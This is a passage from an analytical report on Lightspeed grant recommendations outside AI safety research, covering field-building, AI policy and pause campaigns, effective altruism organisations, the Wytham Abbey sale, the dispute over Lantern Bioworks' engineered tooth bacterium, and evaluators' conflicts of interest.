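The Long-Term Future Fund's report shows that this would be easy to fix. Zhang and colleagues give a purpose and an outcome even for a $1,500 grant, which paid for computing in Joshua Clymer's study of whether AI models that learn to follow instructions on easy tasks also follow them on hard ones. He published the paper, which found that they often do not. The fund does make exceptions for privacy. Thirteen recipients, who received a total of $529,819, asked it not to report on their grants at all.

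## What did the other grants pay for, and which were disputed?

The 64 entries outside AI safety research total $5.6 million. Most went to people who train newcomers, organise events or try to influence law and policy. A few have no obvious link to AI, including one for Lantern Bioworks, a company that sells a bacterium meant to prevent tooth decay. Three recipients became the subject of public arguments: Lantern Bioworks, the conference venue Wytham Abbey and the blogger Elizabeth Van Nostrand. Critics took issue with the recipients rather than with Lightspeed for funding them.

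### Training, events and public information

The two largest field-building entries are for MATS: $297,818 for the main programme, SERI MATS, which a speculation grant had already covered, and $282,300 for its London arm.

Training researchers also creates costs for other funders. In the Long-Term Future Fund's report for May 2023 to March 2024, Zhang and colleagues list at least ten grants, worth about $242,000, whose descriptions mention MATS. Most paid people to continue research they had begun there. The fund's managers decided to support Gabriel Mukobi, a Stanford master's student, partly because they thought he was better than the median MATS graduate at finding his own direction.

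The $229,000 for Epistea, a Czech nonprofit, was for general support. Epistea was also the receiving charity for the Alignment of Complex Systems group, so $460,500 of Lightspeed's money was due to pass through it. The $187,500 entry for the "Gleave Alignment Summit" presumably refers to Adam Gleave, who heads the research organisation FAR AI. If so, Lightspeed recommended a total of about $660,000 for FAR AI and its leader's summit.

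Two entries concern AI Safety Info, a website with a large collection of questions and answers for newcomers. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, started the site, and Stampy is its mascot. "Miles AI Safety Info" received $97,000, all in tranche 2, and "Stampy's AI Safety Info" received $99,000, mostly in tranche 1. The different tranches suggest two separate requests, perhaps one for Miles and one for the site's other contributors, but the labels don't confirm this.

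In the same period, the Long-Term Future Fund gave Miles $121,575 for videos, the site and other outreach, and gave $99,330 to Alignment Ecosystem Development, a nonprofit that helps maintain the site and about 14 other projects. Linchuan Zhang doubted that Miles's other work was as valuable as his videos, which typically attract 100,000 to 200,000 views. One fund manager strongly supported the grant to Alignment Ecosystem Development, but two others who had studied it closely were unconvinced. Some worried that the nonprofit was doing too many things at once, and that a poor first impression might put newcomers off the field. The grant passed after a vote. These doubts apply equally to the $196,000 from Lightspeed.

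One of the smallest awards, $2,200, went to "Filan AI Risk Podcast". That would have covered about one episode at the rate the Long-Term Future Fund had paid Daniel Filan for 12 earlier ones.

### Policy, law and campaigns to halt AI

Four entries account for $1.28 million of the $1.57 million that went to AI policy, law and advocacy. The table lists Lightspeed as the only funder of each.

- **Schnabel AI Safety Litigation ($404,200)** is the third-largest entry in the round. The label suggests using the courts to make AI developers more careful, but it names no case, client or law firm.
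- **Campos Safer AI Project ($325,800)** presumably refers to Siméon Campos, the founder of SaferAI, a French nonprofit that rates how well AI companies manage risk.
- **Legal Priorities Project ($302,900)** did legal research on large-scale risks, and later renamed itself the Institute for Law & AI.
- **Campaign for Responsible AI ($250,000)** received general support, all in tranche 1.

The $1.57 million does not include the $226,500 for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that works on other extreme risks as well as AI. The think tank depended less on Lightspeed, since the Future of Life Institute was to give it $769,000, according to the same table.

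Three more entries supported campaigns to halt AI development. The largest, at $88,900, was for Holly Elmore, who later founded PauseAI US. PauseAI, a campaign group that began in the Netherlands that year, received $20,000. "Colbourn AGI Moratorium" received $30,000 for the cause named in its label, a ban on building artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most mental work). Only Elmore received more in tranche 2.

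Supporters of a halt argue that nobody knows how to control a system much more capable than people, so companies should stop until somebody does. Opponents reply that governments could not enforce a halt everywhere, and that it might let less careful developers take the lead. This disagreement is about policy and doesn't depend on who funded the campaigners. In the same round, the evaluators were willing to fund both campaigns against building advanced AI and research on building it safely.

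### Effective altruism organisations and other causes

Three teams shared the $405,000 for the Centre for Effective Altruism. The Events team ($166,000) runs the movement's conferences, the Online team ($126,000) runs its main discussion forum, and the Community Health and Special Projects team ($113,000) deals with complaints and conflicts among its members.

The Long-Term Future Fund was short of money when it received $197,659 from Lightspeed. *April 2023*, an earlier report on the fund's grants (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), states that the fund had $992,871 in reserve on 3 July 2023, three days before Lightspeed's deadline, and had recently been spending about $1 million a month. It had also put on hold the weakest 40% or so of the grants that met its standard. Lightspeed's contribution would have covered about six days of spending, or five grants of the average size the fund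 paid over the following months.

Only $33,930 clearly went to biosecurity, through SecureDNA's grant and a $1,000 entry for "AI-Bio Policy". In the same table, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended $1.44 million for SecureDNA, SecureBio and a project on pandemic defence. Lightspeed chose its amounts first, so SFF's recommendations don't explain the small total. Lightspeed's evaluators may have expected SFF to fund the field, or may have had few good applications to choose from.

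The evaluators also funded a wide range of other work, including $126,600 for a rationality research project in Sweden, $59,200 to hire an assistant (apparently for the philosopher Nick Bostrom), $30,000 for a study of war strategy, and $16,800 for work on the replication crisis, the discovery that many published scientific results don't hold up when other researchers repeat the experiments.

### Wytham Abbey

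Effective Ventures bought Wytham Abbey, a historic manor house near Oxford, in April 2022 as a venue for events, using £17 million from Open Philanthropy. Critics within effective altruism thought that buying what some called a "castle" had damaged the movement's reputation, and that money lost on it could have bought malaria nets. Others pointed out that holding the events elsewhere would also have cost money.

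The project's main funders decided that it no longer met their standard, and Effective Ventures put the house up for sale in May 2024 at £15 million. It sold in November 2025 for £5.95 million, according to Civil Society's *Historic manor house sold by crypto-backed charity for under £6m* (2026). One commenter blamed the low price on a rush to escape bad publicity. Effective Ventures (2025) replied that the price matched expert advice on a weak market for country estates, and that keeping the house would have meant speculating on future prices. The house was also on the market for 18 months, which is evidence against a rushed sale.

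Lightspeed recommended $76,000 for the venue, but a $275,000 speculation grant had already covered that amount, so Lightspeed itself was to pay nothing. A critic could still fault its evaluators for endorsing the venue, but their recommendation did not cost Tallinn or anyone else money.

### Lantern Bioworks and the tooth bacterium

Lantern Bioworks received $72,000, all in tranche 2. Its product, Lumina, is a genetically engineered version of *Streptococcus mutans*, a mouth bacterium that causes cavities by turning sugar into lactic acid. In the 1980s the researcher Jeffrey Hillman found a natural strain that kills competing bacteria with an antibiotic called mutacin-1140. He later altered the strain to produce alcohol instead of acid. In theory, people could brush the altered strain onto their teeth once and it would permanently replace the harmful bacteria.

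Hillman's company, Oragenics, never completed a human trial. According to an account quoted in *Updates on Lumina Probiotic*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was to blame because it demanded 100 volunteers aged 18 to 30 who had removable dentures and lived alone, far from schools.

Lantern Bioworks' founder, Aaron Silverbook, had led operations for five years at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. His funding request on Manifund, *Because I think curing cavities for everyone would be "based", actually*, mentions an application to Lightspeed for "a different phase of this project". All the Manifund money went towards getting the strain from Oragenics, so Lightspeed's grant was probably for something else.

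Lantern offered the treatment for $20,000 at a conference in Honduras in early 2024 and then took orders at about $250. In the United States it sells Lumina as a cosmetic, which needs no trials. *The Need for Stronger Regulation of Engineered Live Microbes as Foods* (Snitkoff and David, 2026) describes Lumina as outside the rules for both food and drugs.

Trevor Klee, who runs drug development companies, argues in *Please don't take Lumina's anticavity probiotic* that a product meant to prevent a disease is legally a drug and that Lantern should have tested it as one. He also doubts the story about the dentures. His main medical worries are that the bacterium could upset the gut by producing an antibiotic in the mouth for decades, and that users could pass the bacterium to babies, who would be especially vulnerable. Klee thinks Lantern should have used another strain Hillman had made, which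 dies without a particular amino acid.

In *Lumina Probiotic response to critics*, Silverbook relies on the company's scientific adviser, Dr Merritt. Merritt says that the bacteria make only enough antibiotic to kill neighbouring bacteria within millimetres, and that saliva dilutes the rest. Some people already carry natural strains that make the same substance. Merritt also thinks the bacterium is very unlikely to pass its antibiotic genes to other bacteria, because such transfers are rare and the strain lacks a gene that facilitates them.

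These replies make serious harm to the gut look unlikely. The amount of alcohol also seems trivial, since Silverbook puts it at 0.032 grams a day, compared with about 12 grams in a shot of vodka. But the replies don't show that Lumina prevents cavities, or that it won't spread to people who didn't choose to use it. In Scientific American's *This Start-Up Wants You to Put Custom Bacteria on Your Teeth*, Jennifer Kuzma of North Carolina State University says nobody can establish safety or effectiveness without human trials. Other researchers in the article think it could spread between people, although Hillman says establishing a new strain takes 100 to 1,000 times more bacteria than people normally exchange. Lantern's own evidence at that point came from swabs and questionnaires from about fifty volunteers.

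Silverbook told the magazine Undark that a clinical trial would turn Lumina into a drug, which he could not sell without "half a billion dollars and 10 years". He thinks the underlying question is whether regulators save more people by blocking bad products than they harm by delaying good ones. That is a reasonable question, but it doesn't make Lumina a cosmetic. In the Manifund request, the company's stated aim was to "cure cavities for everyone forever". Lantern later removed similar language from its website on a lawyer's advice.

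Silverbook sent Klee an angry email calling the post defamatory, and a contractor then threatened to sue. Silverbook later apologised for both messages, and Lantern did not sue. Klee removed a section about manufacturing after talking with Silverbook.

Klee names FTX and Manifund as Lantern's funders but does not mention Lightspeed. The Manifund discussion raises the question of whether a company that hopes to make a profit should receive a grant at all, which also applies to Lightspeed. Two of Manifund's grantmakers each put in $20,000 as an investment, with any profits going back into their budgets for future grants. The Lightspeed table does not show whether its $72,000 came on similar terms.

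### Van Nostrand's three projects

Elizabeth Van Nostrand received $101,800 across three entries: $60,000 for vegan nutrition, $22,500 for a review of research on stimulants and $19,300 for a study of how scientific paradigms develop. Her later funding request, *EVN General Support Application*, lists follow-up grants from Lightspeed in April 2024 of $35,000 for "vegan nutrition and epistemics" and $3,000 for paradigms. Both match her tranche 2 amounts in the table, which is the clearest evidence of when tranche 2 arrived.

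She had earlier proposed testing vegans in effective altruism for nutritional problems. In autumn 2023 she published a much more contentious post, *EA vegan advocacy is not truthseeking*, in which she accused vegan advocacy of having "actively lied and raised the cost for truthseeking". Soto, one of the people she criticised, replied that she had badly misrepresented their exchange. She had written that Soto considered careless vegan diets a made-up problem, which Soto denied ever believing. Another reader listed six places where her descriptions did not seem to match what people had written.

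These are serious complaints about a post on honesty, but Lightspeed may not have paid for it. Lightspeed still gave $35,000 for closely related work about six months after the post.

In *Grant Making and Grand Narratives*, Van Nostrand (2023) also criticises Lightspeed's application form for asking what impact a project will have "on the world". She thinks the question pushes people with modest projects to exaggerate, rewards those who don't mind lying and discourages those who lack confidence. While applying for the stimulant review, she added a plan for personalised medication trials that she didn't want to run, then removed it before submitting. She preferred Lightspeed to other funders in one respect, because it promised to ask follow-up questions, so applicants did not have to defend every step in advance.

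### Conflicts of interest

Knowing the evaluators could also help an applicant. In one successful application, Van Nostrand wrote little more than that the project would improve thinking within effective altruism. She felt she could stop there partly because she had "a pretty good model of the judges". Lightspeed had deliberately chosen evaluators whose networks included applicants. An equally good applicant from outside those networks might not have known how much to write.

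The clearest potential conflict of interest concerns the Long-Term Future Fund. Bergal and colleagues list Habryka as one of its four permanent managers in mid-2023, and he co-wrote both of the fund's reports discussed here. Lightspeed, which his organisation ran, then recommended $197,659 for the fund. The table does not show whether he took part in that decision. He had mentioned his work for the fund in the launch post, and the money was for regranting, so it would not have enriched him. SFF's separate group of evaluators also recommended a grant to the fund, of $564,000, nearly three times as much.

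Lightcone took no money from its own programme, so Lightspeed's evaluators did not have to judge the organisation that was paying them. Its $410,000, including a $250,000 speculation grant, came from SFF. SFF's largest donor was also Tallinn, and Lightcone had helped write its software.

Manifund was more open about a similar problem. When Austin Chen considered funding Lantern, he wrote on the public project page that Silverbook had invested in his company, Manifold Markets. The Lightspeed table has no such notes, so readers cannot tell which evaluators had ties to which applicants.

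### Did any evaluator publicly object?

No grant in SFF's table has the asterisk that marks public dissent, but people may still have objected to Wytham Abbey, Lantern or the campaigns for a halt. The asterisk is only for objections from "Recommenders", and it probably covered just the six people who judged SFF's own round, because the page first uses the word for them and only later applies it to Lightspeed's separate group as well. Those six may never have assessed most of Lightspeed's grants, since few of the entries show money from any source but Lightspeed.

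Even if Lightspeed's five evaluators could have used the asterisk, its absence would be only weak evidence that they agreed. An evaluator could think a grant was a waste of money without wanting to publicly disown it, and the S-Process would still fund it if a colleague ranked it highly enough.
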